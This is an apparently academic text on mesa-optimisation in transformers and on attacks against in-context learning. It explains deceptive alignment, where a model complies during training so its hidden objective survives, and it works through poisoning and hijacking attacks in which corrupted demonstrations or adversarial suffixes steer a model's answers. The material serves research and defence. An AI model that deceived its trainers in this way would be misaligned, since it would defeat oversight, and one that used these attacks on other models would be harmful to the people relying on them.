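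The vocabulary for this worry comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Training is an optimiser in this sense because it searches through possible weights. If it produces a network that is also an optimiser, they call that network a *mesa-optimiser* and its internal objective the *mesa-objective* ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta").

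The definition concerns what happens inside a system, not how the system behaves. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but its designer, not the cap, searched for a way to do so.

Mesa-optimisation matters for alignment because training selects networks by their outputs, without directly checking the mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a network trained to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in those mazes. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, a network with the second objective would navigate skilfully to a red object instead of a door. *Inner alignment* is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the training objective. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) extends the concern to next-word prediction, where the two objectives also only have to agree on the training data.

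The most serious case is *deceptive alignment*, in which a system pursues the training objective only to protect a different objective from modification. Suppose a system has five runs, its weights can change only after the first and second, and training rewards reaching corner A, while its mesa-objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. If the system goes to B on the first run, training corrects it and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then to B, it reaches B three times. According to Hubinger and colleagues, this behaviour requires that the mesa-objective extend across weight updates, that the system have a model of the training objective, and that it expect the threat of modification to end.

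### An optimiser learnt from sequences

Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, applied the term to small transformers. Unlike the regression models, these were trained to predict the next item in a sequence, as language models are. Each sequence followed the rule s_{t+1} = W s_t, plus noise, where s_t is a vector and W is a matrix that rotates or reflects it, drawn at random for each sequence.

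Their hypothesis was that this training installs a gradient-based procedure in the forward pass. The procedure fits a matrix Φ to the sequence so far and then predicts Φ s_t. Its in-context loss is the squared error on the steps already seen:

```
L_t(Φ) = ½ Σ |s_{i+1} − Φ s_i|²     for i = 1, …, t−1
```

They first showed by construction that one linear attention layer can take a gradient step on this loss, provided that each position holds both the current and the previous vector. Starting from Φ = 0 with step size η, the prediction is

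```
η Σ s_{i+1} (s_i·s_t)
```

Suppose W is a quarter turn and the sequence so far is (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0). The latest vector's dot product is −1 with the first vector and 0 with the second. With η = 1, the prediction is −1 times the vector that followed the first, (0, 1), which gives the correct answer, (0, −1). The step is exact here because the first two vectors are perpendicular and have length one. It is generally only approximate, but von Oswald and colleagues showed that further layers can transform the inputs so that the final step comes closer and closer to regularised least squares.

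The evidence that training finds this procedure is strongest for a single linear layer. Its trained weights showed the constructed pattern, and its error matched that of one well-tuned gradient step. In a six-layer linear model, researchers could replace the 3,200 parameters of each attention head with 16, but the resulting formula was too complicated to identify with the constructed algorithm. They instead trained *probes*, which are linear decoders that read a chosen quantity from the model's internal state. They trained one probe to decode the next item in the sequence and another to decode the transformed input that the constructed algorithm computes as an intermediate step. Both quantities became easier to decode in later layers and longer sequences, including in full transformers with softmax and MLPs. As sequences grew longer, a seven-layer transformer's error also fell almost exactly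 as the error of seven steps of the constructed algorithm did, although the researchers had tuned the algorithm for accuracy and not to resemble the transformer.

The first probe is weak evidence, because any model that improves its prediction layer by layer would pass it. The second is more specific, but a probe can only show that a quantity is present, not that the model uses it. The matching error curves are evidence about behaviour, which doesn't settle whether a system is an optimiser, as the bottle cap illustrates.

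Training does not always lead to this algorithm either. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied one linear layer on noiseless sequences in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*. They proved that training from a suitable starting point reaches the one-step optimiser if the first vector's distribution meets a symmetry condition, which independent coordinates with mean zero satisfy. Without such conditions, the trained layer generally does not perform plain gradient descent on the squared error.

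Even when the optimiser emerges, it may predict badly. In one dimension, a gradient step averaged over the sequence gives the right answer multiplied by η s_1², so a single step size η can work for every sequence only if s_1² is always the same. Zheng and colleagues proved that the learnt optimiser can't recover the correct next item when the first vectors are drawn from a standard normal distribution.

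Von Oswald and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on language. They trained small transformers with up to four attention layers on the Pile, a large collection of English text. In some versions they replaced the softmax attention after the first layer with linear attention, and in others with a *mesa-layer*, which solves the least-squares problem exactly. The mesa-layer versions predicted text better than the linear ones. This is only weak evidence that ordinary transformers contain a learnt optimiser. The researchers had reasoned that an exact solver should help if ordinary transformers already approximate one, but a more capable layer might help whatever ordinary transformers do. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) accepts that transformers can mesa-optimise in controlled experiments but leaves open whether training on language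 leads them to do so.

### Optimisers that engineers build in

The mesa-layer has since become part of a larger language model. Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, made it fast enough to train models with up to a billion parameters on 50 billion tokens. At every token, each attention head solves

```
minimise over Φ:   ½ Σ ζ_i |v_i − Φ k_i|²  +  ½ tr(Φ Λ Φᵀ)
```

where k_i and v_i are the head's key and value vectors for token i, ζ_i reduces the weight of older tokens, and Λ penalises large entries in Φ. The head then applies the best Φ to the current query vector. It finds the answer with an iterative solver, which can stop early when the problem is easy. A stopping rule cut the average number of iterations from 30 to about 9 without a loss in performance.

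The billion-parameter MesaNet matched a comparable transformer on average next-token prediction, although it did better early in a text and worse later. It scored 10.1% against the transformer's 7.0% on word-scrambling tasks with 100 demonstrations, but 41.8% against 52.3% on recalling information from the prompt. A language model that explicitly optimises in context can therefore be competitive, but it needs extra computation.

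MesaNet is only partly a mesa-optimiser because, as von Oswald and colleagues point out, training discovers its objectives but people wrote the procedure that minimises them. Even the objectives have a fixed form, a penalised squared error, and training determines only which vectors each head must map to which. Every head in every layer has its own objective, which is to fit vectors computed from the prompt. It would be strange to call any of these objectives a goal of the model as a whole.

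Hubinger and colleagues suggested building in optimisation as a possible safety measure, because it might make training less likely to produce a separate optimiser and give developers more control over the objective. They warned that the training data would still not fully determine a learnt objective in new situations.

### A learning algorithm inside Llama

A more direct approach is to look for a learnt algorithm in a pretrained model. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) tested Meta's Llama 3 70B on simple games described in text. In one game, the model chose left or right twice per round and received a reward only after the second choice. The prompt told it to maximise reward. The game lasted 30 rounds, and the choices in the first seven were random. The 70B model often found the best strategy, while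 an 8-billion-parameter version stayed near chance.

Of the three models that Demircan and colleagues fitted to Llama's choices, the best was Q-learning. This algorithm keeps an estimate of each action's long-run value and corrects it by the *temporal difference error*:

```
error = reward + γ · (best estimated value at the next step) − current estimate
```

Here γ sets the weight given to later rewards. To look for this error inside Llama, the researchers trained sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's internal state as a combination of a few active features. One feature had a correlation of 0.58 with the error, and switching it off made Llama play significantly worse. In a second task, Llama predicted the moves of a Q-learning agent on a grid. Switching off four features that tracked the agent's errors reduced Llama's accuracy far more than switching off unrelated features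 from the same layers.

This is better evidence of a learning algorithm in a language model than the similarity scores in the previous section, because the interventions changed behaviour. But the objective in the first game came from the prompt, and the values in the grid task belonged to the agent whose moves Llama was predicting. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish between a system that adopts the training objective as its own and one that only models it as a fact about its situation. Llama's features in the grid task could likewise be only a model of another agent's values.

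### Search, persistence and divergence

The alignment worry requires an internal search, and for deceptive alignment that search must serve an objective that persists across weight updates and differs from the training objective. The toy results give some evidence of such a search. Hubinger and colleagues count learning algorithms as optimisers, so it is reasonable to call a network that improves Φ over several layers an optimiser. The case is weaker for a single layer, which computes one answer from a formula without comparing candidates.

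In both cases the search is over ways to predict a sequence, not over actions in the world. The loss L_t adds up errors on items already in the prompt, which the model's next output can't change. A procedure that minimises this loss therefore can't reduce it by influencing its surroundings. A language model's own outputs become part of the prompt as it writes, but they would count as fixed data in this loss too.

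The toy objective doesn't persist in the way deceptive alignment requires. Φ starts from the same value for every prompt, and the fitted version disappears when the prompt ends. The weights keep only the procedure for fitting the next sequence. Even if "fit the current sequence" counts as a standing objective, it contains no term for later prompts or for changes to the weights. On Hubinger and colleagues' account, a system with such an objective has no incentive to influence how training changes it.

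The toy objective also matches the training objective by design. Von Oswald and colleagues chose sequences for which minimising squared error on the items so far (the in-context loss) is a statistically sound way to reduce squared error on the next item (the training loss).

They came closest to showing divergence when they gave the sequence-trained transformers regression prompts of the form x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2 and so on. The transformers had learnt to treat every item as a function of the one before, so they fitted the meaningless step from y_1 to x_2 along with the real one from x_1 to y_1. With n demonstrations, this adds n − 1 false pairs. Prediction error rose before it fell, and a least-squares program given the same false pairs behaved similarly. As in the maze with red doors, a rule that worked throughout training failed on a new task. But the transformers became less accurate rather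 than competently pursuing some other goal. Fine-tuning a single separator token to place between demonstrations considerably improved their accuracy.

*Institutional AI* (2026) treats mesa-optimisation as a structural problem that is likely in capable systems, and warns that safety mechanisms built around the training objective may not extend to the mesa-objective. The toy results give some support to the claim that mesa-optimisation is likely, at least for optimisers that make predictions. They give almost no support to the warning, which depends on the mesa-objective being different from the training objective.

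### An optimiser that nobody wrote

Someone who shares the alignment worry can accept all of this and still find the toy results important, because they show that ordinary training can produce an optimiser that nobody programmed. In 2019 this was largely speculation. Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimisation mainly in more advanced systems, and thought that producing it in the systems of the time would require an artificial setup.

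The toy results also fit one of their main arguments, that varied tasks favour mesa-optimisers. Suppose that training has a total budget P of optimisation to spend on N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own strategy. Building a network that can do an amount x of optimisation for itself costs f(x), and training divides what remains among the N situations. The total optimisation applied to each situation is then

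```
(P − f(x))/N + x
```

As N grows, the first term shrinks and the network's own contribution x matters more. The dynamical sequences are an extreme case because each one uses a new W, which makes memorisation useless, and training did find a general fitting procedure. This is a good reason to think that a network trained only to predict can contain an optimiser.

The reply is weaker as an argument about language models' goals. The setup was artificial, much as Hubinger and colleagues had anticipated, with tasks for which fitting a linear model is close to the best strategy. Their budget argument also concerns only whether an optimiser appears, not what its objective will be. Researchers could study the objective in the toy model by training transformers on sequences for which two in-context losses lead to the same predictions, then testing them on sequences for which the predictions differ.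 That would reproduce the problem of the red doors in a model small enough to analyse.

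## One corrupted example that dictates the prediction

Even a learning rule with a harmless objective is a security problem if an attacker can choose some of its data. Anwar and colleagues proved that the one-layer linear transformer is vulnerable to the simplest form of hijacking attack, in which an attacker changes a single pair in the prompt to make the layer output any number they choose.

### The theorem and its proof

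Suppose a prompt has M pairs and the attacker wants the output t. The attacker replaces pair j with a new pair (x′, y′). Because the layer adds up one term per pair, its prediction becomes

```
prediction = (1/M) · [ y′ (x′·Γ⁻¹x_q) + R ]

where  R = Σ y_i (x_i·Γ⁻¹x_q)   over the untouched pairs
```

Setting the prediction equal to t and rearranging gives

```
y′ (x′·Γ⁻¹x_q) = M t − R
```

Any pair that satisfies this equation forces the output t. An attacker who can change only the label can keep the old input and find the new label by dividing both sides by the input's similarity score, x_j·Γ⁻¹x_q. This fails only if the score is zero, which has probability zero for Gaussian inputs. An attacker who can change only the input can keep the old label, as long as it is nonzero, then point x′ along Γ⁻¹x_q and adjust its length. Either the input or the label can therefore look ordinary. Both attacks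 require knowing the layer's weights, the query and the rest of the prompt.

The theorem also covers the layer during training. If training begins from the starting point that Zhang and colleagues used, the layer keeps the same form throughout, with some other matrix in place of Γ⁻¹, so stopping early or training for longer does not prevent one corrupted example from dictating the prediction.

In the four-demonstration prompt from the first section, the layer answered 1.29 where the truth was 3. Suppose an attacker wants −10. The layer multiplies each label by x_i·x_q, adds up the results and divides by 4 × 1.75 = 7, so the sum must be −70. The last three demonstrations contribute 5. The first must then contribute −75, and since its x_i·x_q is 2, its label has to change from 2 to −37.5. The attacker could equally well have picked another demonstration:

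| Demonstration changed | x_i·x_q | True label | Label that forces −10 from the layer | Label that forces −10 from least squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 2 | −37.5 | −17.5 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | −1 | −80 | −40 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 1 | −25.3 | −12 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | 3 | −76 | −36 |

Demonstrations that resemble the query give the attacker more influence over the prediction. An attacker who had to leave the first example's label at 2 could instead move its input from (1, 0) to (−15, −7.5). If the attacker can change both the input and the label, each needs a smaller change, for example to an input of about (5.2, 2.6) and a label of about −5.8.

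Changing the first label shifts the least-squares prediction even more on this prompt, because least squares divides the same sum by 3 instead of 7. Anwar and colleagues therefore blame the learning algorithm, which cannot detect and discard outliers, and they note that least squares has the same flaw. Some other methods avoid it. For instance, a fit that minimises the sum of absolute errors would still predict 3 here whatever the first label was, because the other three demonstrations agree exactly.

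### Longer prompts and bounded attackers

The attacker needs a label of larger magnitude when the prompt is longer, because of the factor M in front of t. If each of the four demonstrations appears ten times, making 40, the same layer still predicts 1.29. To force a prediction of −10 by changing one label, the attacker must now set that label to −393.

A label of −393 among labels between −1 and 3 would be easy to notice. A more realistic attacker can make only limited changes, as in Fu and colleagues' theory of adversarial training. Suppose the attacker changes k of the N labels, each by at most B, and no demonstration's similarity score is larger than C in size. Each changed label moves the prediction by at most BC/N, so

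```
change in prediction  ≤  (k/N) · B · C
```

The same order holds for changed inputs, provided each term in the sum is bounded. By this argument, corrupting 5 demonstrations out of 50 does as much damage as corrupting 10 out of 100.

So the toy theory predicts that an attacker without limits needs only one corrupted example to dictate the model's output. If the attacker is limited, the effect depends on the proportion of examples that are corrupted.

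The second prediction relies on the division by N, which softmax attention doesn't have. Under softmax, the weight on a demonstration depends on how its score compares with the others. If a corrupted demonstration scores 5 and seven clean ones each score 0, the corrupted one receives e⁵/(e⁵ + 7) of the weight, or about 95%. An attacker who controls an input may therefore be able to exceed the k/N limit. Boursier and Boyer's proof that long-prompt softmax layers behave like linear ones doesn't rule this out, because it assumes Gaussian inputs, which an attacker doesn't have to supply.

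### Attacks on deeper regression models

Anwar and colleagues next attacked GPT-2-style transformers they had trained on the same regression task, with 20-dimensional inputs and 40 pairs per prompt. No formula gives the right corruption for such a model, so they searched for it. They picked k pairs at random, set the inputs or labels under attack to zero, and adjusted them over 100 gradient steps to bring the model's output closer to a target, which was the answer that a weight vector perpendicular to the true one would give. The main results are for eight-layer models, averaged over 1,000 prompts and three training runs.

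Changing one input was enough to bring the output very close to the target, but successful label attacks generally needed to change several labels. In the linear layer, an attacker can control the output by changing any one label. A likely reason for the difference is that GPT-2-style models rescale the vector at each position to a standard size before attention, so making a label ten times larger does not make its influence ten times larger.

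But the search may also be part of the reason. When the researchers ran a similar search against least squares, attacks on a single label also did much worse than attacks on a single input, even though the algebra guarantees that a suitable label exists. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a model is robust.

The prediction about proportions did better. Models with longer prompts were harder to hijack when the number of corrupted pairs was fixed, but robustness was about the same at every length when the proportion was fixed. This is the pattern k/N implies, and it is more specific than a prediction about the direction of an effect. It isn't evidence for gradient descent in particular, because one example's influence on a least-squares fit also shrinks roughly as 1/N. The researchers also trained a separate model for each prompt length, so the result doesn't show what happens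 when one model is given prompts of different lengths.

Depth made no consistent difference to robustness, although work on other attacks has found larger networks harder to fool.

### Training on corrupted prompts

Adversarial training made the models much more robust. At each training step, Anwar and colleagues corrupted one or three pairs with a short, five-step version of their attack and trained the model to give the right answer anyway. Models trained against three corrupted pairs were also much more robust when the attacker corrupted seven. The effect was strongest for attacks on inputs alone or on inputs and labels together.

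Training against one kind of attack only partly protected against others. Training against corrupted labels helped modestly against corrupted inputs, and vice versa. Training against corrupted inputs helped a great deal against attacks on whole pairs, as expected, since 20 of the 21 numbers in a pair belong to the input. Ordinary accuracy fell moderately with label training and very little with input or whole-pair training. The results were nearly the same whether the researchers trained on corrupted prompts from the beginning or only for the last 100,000 steps, after 500,000 ordinary ones.

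This result is impressive, because researchers have found it hard to design robust regression methods by hand, but the one-layer theory can't explain the result. Whatever matrix replaces Γ⁻¹, the layer's output still changes in proportion to each label, so the attack works unless the layer ignores its demonstrations entirely. The deeper models must have learnt some way to discount suspicious pairs that a single linear layer can't implement.

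### Attacks that do not carry over

If two models compute their answers in the same way, a corruption designed for one should also work on the other. Anwar and colleagues used this to test what the deeper models had learnt.

A corrupted example built with the formulas from the proof moved the predictions of trained linear layers almost exactly to the target. On GPT-2-style models of every depth, such examples made the predictions considerably worse but did not move them to the target.

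Attacks designed for least squares gave a more mixed result. Some transformers gave answers close to those of least squares and others did not, and agreement got worse as the target moved further from the true answer. Corrupted inputs designed for a transformer pulled its answers much further from those of least squares. The transformers therefore seem to have weaknesses beyond any they share with least squares.

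Attacks even failed to transfer between models that differed only in their random training seed. They transferred well between models with three or six layers, but less well as the models got deeper. The researchers suggest that large transformers with the same architecture and training may learn different algorithms, though they accept that these could be versions of one algorithm. A more modest explanation is that training constrains a model only on prompts like those in its training data, and attacked prompts are deliberately unlike them. Two networks could therefore agree on all their training prompts and disagree on attacked ones without having learned distinct algorithms.

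Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) show in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression* that models can predict very badly on inputs unlike their training data, even without an attacker. They trained GPT-2-style models on 20-dimensional regression but confined the inputs to a random 10-dimensional subspace. The models predicted well on new prompts from that subspace and very badly on prompts from the 10 dimensions perpendicular to it, although least squares works equally well in both. When the researchers mixed the two kinds of input, the error rose gradually as the unfamiliar part grew. The models' errors also differed from those of least squares applied to the familiar part alone, so the models were not simply ignoring the unfamiliar dimensions.

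Hill and colleagues also report that once the prompt held more than 20 pairs, the models' error on familiar prompts was orders of magnitude higher than that of least squares. But least squares has practically zero error on noiseless data, so almost any other error looks large by comparison. The failure on new dimensions is therefore stronger evidence against the idea that transformers run least squares.

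The toy layer would fail the same test, so the larger models' failure is not evidence against it. If inputs never point in some direction during training, training does not determine what the layer's matrix does in that direction. In this respect, the one-layer theory is a better guide to the larger models than least squares, because the theory includes a component fitted to a particular training distribution.

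Hill and colleagues found that they could recognise unfamiliar prompts from the model's internal state. On familiar prompts, the final representations varied mostly along the same two directions. A test based on those directions accepted 94% of familiar prompts as familiar, but only 19% of prompts from the perpendicular subspace. A similar test might flag corrupted demonstrations, but they applied theirs to shifted inputs, not to attacks.

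Cao, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Robust In-Context Regression under Distributional Uncertainty*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They trained 12-layer models on regression with non-Gaussian weights, inputs or noise, and found that the models matched or beat least squares throughout. In the most relevant test, the noise came from a Student-t distribution with two degrees of freedom, which has infinite variance and produces occasional huge outliers. As the prompt grew longer, the transformer improved but least squares did not. The transformer also beat a method that minimises absolute errors.

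The two results are compatible because Cao and colleagues tested models on the kinds of data the models had trained on, whereas Hill and colleagues did not. Together they suggest that a transformer can learn to resist the kinds of outliers in its training data, which agrees with the adversarial training result, but should not be relied on to resist others. Random outliers are also a milder test than outliers chosen by an attacker. Some of Cao and colleagues' other comparisons give the transformer an advantage. Their exponential and Poisson noise is never negative, so it raises the labels on average. A transformer can learn this shift in training, but their least-squares baseline has no constant term to absorb it.

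So the toy theory's explanation runs into problems in models just one step more complex than the linear layer, before any language is involved. These larger models are still easy to hijack, and the proportion of corrupted pairs still matters. But the formula for the attack fails, changing a single label has much less effect, and training can fix a weakness that can't be fixed in the linear layer.

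### One bad example in a language model

The nearest counterpart to the theorem in pretrained language models is an experiment in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026), which tested four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on two tasks. In the first, each demonstration is a calculation with its operator hidden, such as "8 ? 6 = 14", and the model has to infer whether "?" means plus, minus or times. In the second, the model learns invented words for colours and objects. The models need the demonstrations, since without them they got at most 42% right on the first task and 8% on the second.

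The researchers then changed the answer in one of the four, six or eight demonstrations to follow a different rule. Accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on average and by 58 in the worst case. When the corruption turned a right answer into a wrong one in the operator task, the wrong answer followed the corrupted rule 81% of the time in Qwen3-4B and 71% in Llama-3.2-3B. The task has only two wrong operators, so a model choosing between them at random would follow the corrupted one about half the time. The observed shares are higher, which shows that the bad example pulls answers towards its own rule rather than only making errors more common.

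One bad example can thus change a language model's answer but does not dictate it, since a fall of 16 points means that most answers did not change. This is roughly what one would expect from a vote in which each demonstration has limited weight, and far from the total control that the theorem gives an attacker. The damage is still surprising because the Qwen3 models could reason step by step before answering, and a person who checked the demonstrations one by one would find the odd one out at once.

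The position of the bad example also mattered, another order effect that the toy layer can't produce. The toy bound implies that one bad example should do half as much damage among eight examples as among four. Jiao and colleagues report that substantial damage persisted at eight, but their average covers all lengths, so it doesn't show whether the damage halved.

### Does the proportion matter?

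*Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) provides the best numbers on the proportion of corrupted examples. The attacker leaves the labels alone and changes up to five words, characters or tokens in a demonstration's text, choosing the changes that most distort the model's internal state. The attack aims to lower accuracy rather than force a particular answer. Each prompt contains five demonstrations drawn at random from a pool that the attacker has partly or wholly altered.

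When an attacker poisoned the entire pool of demonstrations by replacing words with near-synonyms, Llama-2 7B's accuracy on film reviews fell by about 70 points, from 88.6% to 18.5%. With 10% of the pool poisoned, accuracy fell by a little over 7 points, and with 20% by 15. These falls are roughly proportional to the share of poisoned demonstrations, which would imply 7 and 14 points. At a 10% rate, 41% of five-example prompts contain at least one poisoned demonstration, so if one were enough for the full effect, accuracy would fall by about 29 points. At 20%, it would fall by about 47.

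This evidence is limited to two measurements on one model and one dataset, and accuracy need not change linearly with a shift in the model's prediction. Even so, it is the closest match between the k/N argument and a real language model, though any roughly additive account of demonstrations would predict the same result.

Other results from He and colleagues fit the toy less well. Guessing between two sentiments would give 50% accuracy, so an accuracy of 18.5% means that the altered text must have pushed the model towards the wrong label or away from valid labels altogether, rather than only removing information. Random labels would ruin the prediction in the toy layer, but here their effect depended on the task. They lowered Llama-2 7B's accuracy from 88.6% to 82.1% on film reviews, much as Min and colleagues' work would suggest, but from 73.1% to 43.6% on a four-way emotion task. GPT-4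 lost only about 10 points with the entire pool poisoned, although the attackers had designed the changes for Llama-2 7B.

The main evidence for hijacking in the strict sense comes from *Hijacking Large Language Models via Adversarial In-Context Learning* by Zhou, Qiang and colleagues (2023), who used gradients to find short suffixes for the demonstrations that would make a model call every film review positive. The attack worked well, but it altered every demonstration, so it can't show whether altering one is enough. On one set of reviews, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on negative reviews fell to 73.4% with two demonstrations, 8.2% with four and 0% with eight. Its accuracy on clean prompts was between 81% and 92%.

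This trend is a problem for the k/N bound. The attacker corrupted all the demonstrations in each case, so the corrupted proportion never changed, yet the attack became far stronger as the number of demonstrations grew. A longer prompt gives the search more places to put tokens that work together, whereas in the linear layer each corrupted pair contributes separately and the total is divided by N.

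Zhou and colleagues also tried adding clean demonstrations as a defence. With four attacked demonstrations, Vicuna-7B classified 19.0% of negative reviews correctly. This rose to 69.6% when clean demonstrations came before the attacked ones, but was 17.8% when they came after. The share of clean examples was the same in both cases, so dilution alone can't explain the recovery. The effect of position also varied by model, as Llama 3.1 8B recovered to a little over 40% with either arrangement.

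In the toy layer, an attacker who reverses the sign of every label exactly reverses the sign of the prediction. In *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy over eight classification tasks was 69.5% with no demonstrations, 79.3% with eight correct ones and 52.8% with eight whose labels were systematically flipped. The flipped labels made the model much less accurate, but it did not adopt the reversed meanings. Unlike the toy layer, a language model already associates a meaning with a label such as "positive". For familiar tasks, then, corrupting every label may not be enough to give an attacker control, while well-chosen nonsense in the text can be.

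### Where the bad example takes effect

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave language models correct or incorrect demonstrations and decoded a prediction from each intermediate layer. The models behaved similarly in the early layers in both cases. After a critical layer, their behaviour diverged, and accuracy with incorrect demonstrations got steadily worse. A set of late attention heads appears to cause part of this decline by attending to false labels in earlier demonstrations and copying them. Removing these heads reduced the decline.

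Jiao and colleagues found a similar division in their models. Linear probes could detect both the correct and the corrupted rule in the early and middle layers, but the models settled on an answer only in the late layers. Disabling five to ten of the heads most responsible for the errors improved accuracy on corrupted prompts by up to 11% in relative terms, although the gain in Qwen3-4B was at most about 2%. Disabling random heads reduced accuracy.

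Copying a label from a demonstration is still a kind of vote, so these findings don't rule out the toy layer's general account of why bad examples do harm. But they trace part of the harm to later layers, which the toy model lacks. Its single layer combines all the evidence in one sum, and a false label that enters the sum stays there. In a deep model, later layers could in principle reject a rule that only one demonstration supports, but certain late heads promote it instead.

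## Whether deeper and larger models resist misleading context better

Some late layers in real models worsen the damage from a bad example, but extra layers might still help in other ways. One toy theory implies that deeper transformers are harder to mislead, but another implies that larger ones are easier to mislead.

The first theory deals with *context hijacking*, in which true statements lead a model to a wrong answer. *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with OpenAI's GPT-2 models, which complete "Rafael Nadal's best sport is" with "tennis". If the prompt first repeats that Nadal is not good at playing basketball, the answer eventually changes to "basketball". The change took two repetitions with the 12-layer model, eight with the 24-layer model and eleven with the 36-layer model.

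### Depth as a series of smaller steps

Li and colleagues turn this into a classification problem. Each input x is a Gaussian vector in d dimensions, and its label is the sign of w·x, which gives the side of a boundary on which x lies. The hidden vectors w have length one and cluster around a common direction β. A trained model can therefore predict labels fairly well without any demonstrations, much as GPT-2 can name Nadal's sport without any context.

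The attacker starts from a query x_q = x_⊥ + σw, where x_⊥ lies on the boundary and σ is the query's signed distance from it. The attacker then puts N copies of x_⊥ in the prompt, each with the label opposite to the query's. A point just across the boundary has that label, so the examples are true but misleading.

The argument has three steps. First, L linear layers can perform L steps of gradient descent on the demonstrations from any starting vector v_0. Second, if the training prompts have n demonstrations, the most accurate choice is to start at a fixed multiple of β and take steps of order 1/(nL). Third, Li and colleagues run this procedure on the misleading prompt. Suppose the correct label is +1, so every misleading example has the label −1. Each step moves the guess v along x_⊥ and brings v·x_⊥ closer to −1 by the same factor:

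```
v_L·x_⊥ + 1 = (1 − a/L)^L · (v_0·x_⊥ + 1)

where a is of order N·d/n
```

Moving along x_⊥ doesn't change the part of v that points along w, so the prediction for the query is

```
σ (v_0·w) − 1 + (1 − a/L)^L · (1 + v_0·x_⊥)
```

The error is the probability that this has the wrong sign. Averaging over queries gives the theorem:

```
error ≤ c_1 − c_2 (1 − a/L)^L
```

The positive constants c_1 and c_2 do not depend on L, N or n. More misleading examples increase a, which shrinks the power and raises the bound. Longer training prompts reduce a and lower the bound. For a fixed a, the power grows with L, so the bound falls as the model gets deeper. (The preprint has a sentence that reverses these directions for the power, although its conclusions are correct.)

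For example, let w and v_0 both be (1, 0), and let the query be (0.1, 2), whose label is +1. Without misleading examples, the prediction is 0.1, which has the right sign. If a = 0.2, one layer predicts −0.1, two layers predict −0.09 and a very deep model predicts about −0.08, all with the wrong sign. Extra depth can correct the sign only for queries between about 0.18 and 0.20 from the boundary.

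### Comparing the formula with GPT-2

Depth has little effect in this example because L steps of size 1/(nL) always add up to 1/n. A deeper model divides the same total movement into smaller steps, and almost all the benefit comes from the first few divisions. With a = 0.5, the power takes these values:

| Layers | (1 − 0.5/L)^L |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.563 |
| 4 | 0.586 |
| 8 | 0.597 |
| 12 | 0.600 |
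| 24 | 0.603 |
| 36 | 0.604 |
| No limit | 0.607 |

The illustrative formula therefore predicts almost no difference between 12 and 36 layers. Since a is proportional to N, about 1.4% more misleading examples would bring the 36-layer model down to the 12-layer model's value, or 3% more if a = 1. The larger GPT-2 model needed 5.5 times as many as the smaller one. Depth would matter more if a were much larger, but the theorem rules that out by assuming that Nd is no greater than about n.

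This mismatch doesn't disprove the theorem, because the theorem omits constants and logarithmic factors and gives only an upper bound on the error. The true error could fall faster than the bound, but a bound this flat can't explain GPT-2's improvement.

A more likely explanation is that the larger models know the facts better. The 36-layer GPT-2 is also wider than the 12-layer one and has about six times as many parameters. In the formula, v_0 represents prior knowledge. If v_0 were three times as long in the example above, even a single layer would predict +0.1 and get the query right. The length of v_0 doesn't depend on depth in the theory, so the theory can't explain this protection as an effect of depth.

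Li and colleagues also tested GPT-2 models with up to 48 layers on people's native languages, citizenships and best sports, and on the cities where landmarks stand. Each set had between 300 and 700 items. On average, deeper models needed more repetitions before their answers changed. The averages leave out items where the answer never changed, even with as many repetitions as the prompt could hold. Models were most robust on these items, so the averages probably understate the advantage of the models that resisted most often. The averages support the direction of the prediction, but the exact numbers are unreliable.

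Li and colleagues provide better evidence about depth itself. They trained GPT-2-style models on the toy classification task with the width held at 256, and deeper models were again more robust. Anwar and colleagues found that depth did not consistently make similar models more robust. However, they searched for the most damaging corruption for each model, while Li and colleagues used the same kind of boundary example for all of them. Depth may therefore help against a fixed attack but not against one that adapts to the model.

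### Larger models that pick up more noise

In *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024) return to a single linear layer doing regression. They measure size by the *rank* r of the attention matrix, the number of independent input directions it can use to compare a demonstration with the query.

They proved that the best layer of rank r keeps the r directions in which the inputs vary most and ignores the rest. In the directions it keeps, it applies the same Γ⁻¹ as the full layer. Suppose that a test prompt has M demonstrations whose labels contain random noise with variance τ². Let C be the variance of the true labels that comes from the directions the layer covers, and U the variance from those it misses. If the training prompts were long, the squared error is approximately

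```
U + [ (r + 1) C + r U + r τ² ] / M
```

A larger rank reduces U but raises the part in brackets, because every extra direction lets in more noise. For example, a task might have label variance 1 and depend only on the first five directions, with 16 demonstrations in the prompt. Without label noise, a rank-5 layer has an error of about 0.38 and a rank-20 layer about 1.31. Label noise of variance 1 raises these errors to 0.69 and 2.56, a larger increase for the rank-20 layer.

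This result depends on the task. If half the label variance came from directions that the rank-5 layer ignores, its error with 100 clean demonstrations would be about 0.56, compared with 0.21 for the rank-20 layer. The theory therefore predicts that larger models do worse only when their extra features are of little use or the prompt has too few examples to estimate them well.

Shi and colleagues found the same trade-off in a two-layer model that classifies inputs by whether two hidden features agree, where size means the number of attention heads. If only 4 of 1,024 features matter, a 6-head model can cover those four, while a 22-head model covers all 1,024. The mean squared noise that the smaller model picks up is then only 3/11 of the larger model's.

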